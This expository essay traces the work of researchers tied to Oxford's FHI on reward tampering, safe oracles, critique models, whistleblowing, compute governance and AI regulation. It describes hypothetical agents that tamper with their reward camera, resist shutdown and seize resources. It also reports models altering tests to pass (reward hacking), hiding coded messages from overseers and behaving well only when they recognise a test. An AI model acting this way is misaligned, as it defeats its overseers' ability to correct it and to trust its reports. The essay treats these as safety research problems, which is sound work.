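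Their main example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to people old enough to drink, and later it serves drinks at the bar. It loses a point if it asks for identification, or if one of the occasional human checks catches a mistake. At the bar it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half of the customers are adults, and the robot can guess correctly from appearance two-thirds of the time. If it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 points per customer. It expects 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, so it does that. Compensating the robot when it moves from the door to the bar removes the advantage of giving everybody a wristband, because the compensation shrinks as the robot's prospects at the bar improve.

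The designers could instead reward the robot only when a human checks the customer's identification. The robot would then behave as if a human always checked, since nothing it does on other occasions affects its reward.

These methods have serious weaknesses, several of which Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledged:

- The agent loses nothing by deleting the compensation scheme. They suggested paying slightly too much, say 6.04 in place of 6, to give it a reason to keep the scheme. But this would also give it a slight reason to cause the switch.
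- The calculation has to use the agent's own expectations. If the designers think it expects 4 under the new reward and it really expects 3, a payment of 6 leaves it worse off and it has a reason to resist.
- An indifferent agent does not help. It has no reason to stop people from using an off switch, but no reason to repair a broken one either. Armstrong and O'Rourke hoped that later work would produce agents that actively assist the people correcting them.

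### Questions for an oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke applied the same idea to oracles, systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still affect the world if people act on its answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the danger of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an oracle rewarded for predictions that come true may word them in a way that makes them come true. A very capable oracle might even persuade its users to release it.

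Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, and an automatic process later checks it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward before people see the answer. It therefore has a reason to predict accurately but none to influence its readers. O'Rourke may have joined this project late, since the indifference paper's reference list credits the 2017 version to Armstrong alone.

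They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6, and for which the oracle predicted 6, actually earned 7.8. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions stayed hidden, but its error never disappeared when people saw them. The oracle correctly predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may not be what its users want to know. It also cannot determine whether a medical treatment works unless doctors test the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

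A second design restricts the oracle to a list of safe answers, such as yes and no. This is useful for choosing among a few options, but the list has to stay short. Even if messages of up to five bits are safe, two oracles that supply five bits each might together produce a dangerous message.

### The box and the camera

O'Rourke and Armstrong tried to control what an agent gains from a change in its reward. Cohen's doctoral work at Oxford dealt with a different weakness. Every reward reaches the agent through some physical process, and the agent may interfere with that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this interference to a 1954 experiment in which researchers used an electrode to stimulate the pleasure centre of a rat's brain directly.

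Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how its reward is provided. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It supposes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, correctly measuring how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The box removes the usual worry that designers have chosen a bad measure.

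The agent now has two explanations of its reward. It could be the number on the box or the number the camera records. The two have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which explanation is right. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper. From then on, the best plan is to keep a high number in front of the camera for as long as possible.

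People would object and switch the agent off, so it needs to stop them. It can also always make its reward slightly more secure, for example by building defences against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would eventually compete with people for energy and leave them too little to grow food.

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen is fairly open about how they could fail.

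| Assumption about a very advanced agent | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person | The task is too narrow to require this |
| It plans rationally and understands the value of information | Designers make it avoid unfamiliar actions |
| It does not dismiss the camera explanation from the start | It knows only chess, so "winning brings reward" is much simpler |
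| It can test the explanations cheaply | It cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some available plan would give it control of its reward | It works in a sealed room |
| It can beat people in a contest over resources | It is not much more capable than they are |

### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The most important objection, which Cohen's interviewers took from the researcher Alex Turner, is that a trained agent does not necessarily aim for reward. Training rewards some behaviour and makes it more common, much as a breeder selects dogs that perform well. The dogs need not know or care that anyone is selecting them. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people have other goals. Someone can also refuse a drug they know would feel intensely rewarding, because they do not want to end up caring only about the drug.

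Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along. If it has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, it must treat the score as information about what to do. In his view, an agent that does this is in effect pursuing reward, whatever its deeper motives. He also considers it implausible that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He added that evolution is slow and cannot anticipate inventions such as sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm can test a policy in imagined situations.

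His reply is convincing for agents that keep learning from rewards while they work, but less so for a system that has stopped learning, which could act on whatever goals its training produced. Even an agent that uses a score to learn how to win may want to win for some other reason, and that reason could stop it from tampering with the score.

By 2025, language models trained with RL on programming tasks sometimes altered the tests that scored their work instead of fixing the program, a form of "reward hacking". This supports Cohen's claim that a system can learn to pursue the score at the expense of the task. But it does not show that the models reason about where reward comes from or aim to protect it in the long term. They may just have learned a trick that worked in training.

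### Cohen's remedies

Cohen's preferred remedy is imitation. No person has taken over the world, so an agent that accurately predicts and copies what a person would do is unlikely to do so. For better-than-human performance, he suggested a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that its more plausible models predict and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. He also proposed sealing an agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the door opens. "Quantilisation", an idea from Jessica Taylor, would copy the better part of human behaviour, such as the top tenth by expected reward. This becomes dangerous if the selection is too strict, because an imperfect imitator gives a small probability to actions no human would take, and a search for one-in-a-trillion behaviour could select them. Cohen did not think IRL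 avoids the problem either, because an agent that infers goals from recorded human actions might conclude that the purpose of the actions was to produce the recording.

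## What did these researchers do after FHI?

Saunders, Sastry, Mindermann and Cohen all began with technical research, and by the end of 2024 each had also taken part publicly in AI policy. Saunders and Sastry went to OpenAI, while Mindermann and Cohen stayed closer to universities. There is little record of O'Rourke beyond his papers with Armstrong.

### Helping people find mistakes

Saunders kept working with Evans for several years. Evans lists three later papers with him: a 2019 report on machine learning projects, a 2020 Ought report on evaluating arguments one step at a time, and a 2021 paper on AI that does not lie. Saunders worked at Google and Ought before he joined OpenAI, according to METR's staff profile, *William Saunders*.

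Saunders moved to OpenAI's alignment team in 2021. His best-documented study there, like *Trial without Error*, dealt with the problem that people cannot carefully check everything a learning system does. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters are careless, a model may learn to write answers that look good but contain the kinds of error raters miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether criticism written by a language model would help people notice more errors.

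The task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique pointed out that the story took place in a video game. The team collected more than 6,000 questions with summaries and trained models to imitate human-written critiques.

For the main experiment they used three summaries for each question. The model wrote one, and a person wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Six people then looked for faults. Each saw one of the three summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model, and had no time limit.

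| | Without model critiques | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which people found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Deliberate flaws that people found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques of the flawed summaries that their author judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Overall, people with help found about 50% more faults. Some of these might have been false alarms, since a person who reads eight complaints may accept a bad one, though the last row of the table suggests this was not a large problem. But most of the extra faults were minor, and even with help people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The model's critiques were also clearly less helpful than human ones.

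Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. But the models could often identify a bad answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrows as models grow. A model is not much use to a human rater if it detects an error but does not describe it.

Cohen thinks this line of research has a more basic limit. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, he discussed "scalable oversight", in which weaker AI systems help to supervise stronger ones. He argued that if the systems are RL agents, the strongest could take control of the rewards and give every overseer the maximum as long as it did nothing. He does not object to systems that imitate people, because a chain of imitated humans supervising one another is much like an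 organisation of humans. Saunders and colleagues trained their critique models by imitation, the method Cohen considers safer. They did not know whether the improvement with size would persist if they used RL.

Saunders then turned to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. He writes in his Alignment Forum profile that he developed a method in which one language model explains features inside another. He later managed four people who built a tool for examining a model's internal workings. He also considered that a model using the explanation method might hide a coded message in its explanation, which would then score well without telling people anything. He suggested testing explanations with a second model, trained to respond as a human reader would and therefore to ignore the code.

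### Leaving OpenAI

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024. On 4 June he and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, and six signed anonymously, including four who still worked there. Saunders helped write the letter, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (2024).

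The letter's argument was mainly about a gap in the law. Whistleblower protections usually cover people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. An employee could therefore see something dangerous, find that it broke no law, and be bound by a confidentiality agreement to discuss it only with the company responsible. The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

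- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no financial retaliation for such criticism
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- freedom to raise concerns publicly, with protection for trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signatories proposed a set of voluntary promises as the remedy, even though they did not trust every company to share information voluntarily.

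Three months later, Saunders asked a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee for legislation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. He thought a company could plausibly build such a system in as little as three years. He wanted legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after a system's release, and an independent oversight body.

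His most specific security allegation was that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He had worked there for three years and spoke from first-hand knowledge, but he gave the senators no dates or technical details. He also said that the Superalignment team, formerly the alignment team, no longer existed, and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

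FAR.AI's page on William Saunders lists a July 2024 paper on "circuits", the parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. The paper found that scores for how faithfully a circuit explains a model's behaviour depend partly on the method researchers choose. Saunders also worked at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, but has since left. On a page last updated around autumn 2025, Evans lists him as an alignment science researcher at Anthropic.

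His return to an AI company is less at odds with his Senate testimony than it may seem. He testified that the pressure to develop AI quickly affected the whole industry and that companies should not make these decisions alone, but he did not say that safety researchers should refuse to work for them.

### The case for governing computing power

Sastry moved further from technical research. According to his profile at MATS, a programme that pairs junior safety researchers with mentors, he worked in OpenAI's Policy Research team on forecasting, security policy and the governance of computing power. He was the first of 19 authors on a long report about governing computing power. His co-authors included Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at FHI, and Richard Ngo, whom Evans mentored in 2018.

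Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the things a developer needs to build an AI system. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and therefore hard to control. Computing power, or "compute", comes from physical chips, and the report gives four reasons why a government can control these more easily:

- Training an advanced model can take thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide.
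- A supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip, or a cloud company can refuse to rent one out.
- Officials can measure the amount of compute and set a threshold.
- A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of the chips, so there are few places to regulate.

A government could use this control to learn more about AI development, by requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs or by keeping an international register of chips. It could influence which systems companies build by giving more compute to beneficial research. It could also enforce rules directly. For example, several parties might each have to approve a risky training run before the chips would carry it out.

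Sastry and colleagues discuss these as possibilities, and disagreed about which would be desirable. They also discuss the dangers at length. Monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and control over chips could concentrate power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing any controls regularly.

The argument is strongest for the largest models. Better algorithms and chips gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that covers a dangerous system one year may miss an equally dangerous one later. Some specialised models, including military ones, may be dangerous without needing much compute. The report acknowledges both problems and treats control of compute as one part of AI governance.

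Sastry had left OpenAI by January 2025, when the first International AI Safety Report listed him as independent. That year he co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on how to govern the AI systems that companies use internally. A company may use a more capable model internally before selling it, though much of the public debate is about models already on sale. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) cites the primer.

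### Reports for governments

Mindermann moved into policy work through a scientific assessment of advanced AI. After his doctorate, he worked with Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Bengio chaired the assessment, a shared account of the evidence that governments had requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Mindermann was Scientific Lead for the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2024) and then for the full report.

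*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists Mindermann as the contact for its content, though Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. Ninety-six experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. They summarised the evidence on general-purpose AI's capabilities, its risks and ways to reduce those risks. They recommended no specific policies and said they disagreed on several questions.

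Such an assessment is also hard to keep current. The experts finished writing the report on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done much better than earlier models on several difficult tests. Bengio had to add a note to tell readers that AI had become more capable since the experts assessed the risks.

Mindermann had a smaller part in the second report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists him as Scientific Adviser to the Chair during the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and as a consultant after that. The report focused on risks from the most capable systems and left out subjects such as copyright and environmental damage.

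Several other people from FHI contributed. Sastry was in the writing group for both full reports. Tamay Besiroglu, who had come to FHI as an intern to model AI races, helped write the interim report and the first full report. Anders Sandberg informally reviewed the second full report.

Mindermann has also continued his own research. He co-authored a 2023 paper with Evans on detecting a language model's lies by asking it a fixed set of unrelated questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists him as a research affiliate, and Mila lists him as a research collaborator.

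### Agents that nobody can safely test

Cohen gave his evidence to the House of Commons as a doctoral student. Later, as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, he turned his theoretical argument about reward into a proposal for regulation. He published it in *Science* in 2024 as "Regulating advanced artificial agents", with Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell.

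The proposal covers "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to make plans and to prefer those more likely to achieve a given goal over a long period. The main example is an RL agent that maximises reward over many years. Cohen explained the reasoning to the Center for AI Policy. A developer might want to know whether a very capable agent would escape human control if it could. A realistic test has to give the agent a chance to escape, and it might succeed. An artificial test is safe only while the agent mistakes it for the real thing, because an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until its release.

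Researchers might therefore get reassuring results for years from agents that could not recognise a test, and still learn nothing about the first agent able to recognise one. Cohen concluded that governments should ban developers from building long-term planning agents above a certain capability level. Lawmakers would write the definition into law and choose measurable proxies for capability. They could relax the ban once researchers had a reliable way to show that such an agent was safe.

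There is already some evidence for the premise about testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed. A test is less informative if the model can recognise it, though this finding does not show that the models were hiding a wish to escape.

The ban itself is harder to defend. Cohen accepts that it would also stop some harmless systems, because nobody can tell in advance which ones are harmless. Which systems it covered would depend heavily on the proxies used for capability and on whether language models count as long-term planners. In the interview, he called the models of the time RL agents, though not very strong ones, since most of their ability came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied more on training after the imitation stage, so the ban might cover more systems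 now than it would have then.

Cohen is also linked to LawZero, an AI safety organisation that Bengio launched in 2025. LawZero's *Michael Cohen* describes his work on agents that should behave safely no matter how rational they are. It lists him as a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley and mentions no post at LawZero, so he may be a collaborator rather than an employee.

### The twelve people on Evans's list

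Evans publishes a table of the people he has mentored and their current jobs. Twelve of the entries are for 2016 to 2018. The projects below come from their joint papers and from FHI's updates.

| Name | Year | Project with Evans | Tie to FHI | Latest role listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Abel | 2016 | Human guidance for any RL agent | Collaborator | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
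| David Krueger | 2016 | Active RL | Collaborator | Assistant professor, Mila |
| Daniel Filan | 2016 | Online textbook | Co-author, status unclear | Senior research manager, MATS |
| John Salvatier | 2016 | Textbook and both RL projects | Co-author, status unclear | Independent researcher |
| William Saunders | 2017 | HIRL | Intern | Alignment researcher, Anthropic |
| Girish Sastry | 2017 | HIRL, slow judgments | Intern | Independent policy researcher |
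| Neal Jean | 2017 | HIRL, slow judgments | Intern | Chief executive, Beacons |
| Ryan Carey | 2017 | Slow judgments | Collaborator at Ought | Optiver |
| Chris Cundy | 2017 | Slow judgments | Worked at Oxford, status unclear | Research scientist, FAR.AI |
| Richard Ngo | 2018 | No joint paper listed | Unclear | Independent, formerly OpenAI |
| Zachary Kenton | 2018 | Slow judgments, safe RL | Worked at Oxford, status unclear | Staff research scientist, Google DeepMind |
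| Tom McGrath | 2018 | Slow judgments | Worked at Oxford, status unclear | Chief scientist, Goodfire |

Seven of the twelve probably work on AI safety. The clearest cases are Saunders, Sastry, Filan and Cundy. McGrath's company, Goodfire, works on interpretability, which most people in the field would count as safety research. Kenton's and Krueger's job titles do not mention safety, but both still publish on it. Abel does other AI research, mainly on the foundations of RL. Jean and Carey have left the field. Jean is at Beacons, which makes software for people who earn money through social media, and Carey is at Optiver, a trading firm. Ngo and Salvatier are independent, and the table does not give their subjects.

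FHI's updates for 2017 list only Saunders, Sastry and Jean as interns. Some of the others may have been interns too, especially Cundy, Kenton and McGrath, who did their work in Oxford. Abel and Krueger were affiliated with other universities.

The table has no entries for 2019 or 2020. It lists Stephanie Lin and Lukas Finnveden for 2021 to 2022, during the hiring freeze, but does not show whether either had a post at FHI. Lin was the first author of TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. The larger models of the time did worse on it than smaller ones.

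Evans made this list himself, as a mentor, and does not explain how he chose the names. Clare Lyle, who worked with him on active RL in 2017, is not in the table, and Sebastian Schulze appears separately as a past collaborator. Armstrong's collaborators, including Mindermann and O'Rourke, are also missing, so O'Rourke's absence does not mean that he gave up research. His two 2017 papers with Armstrong do not show what he did next.
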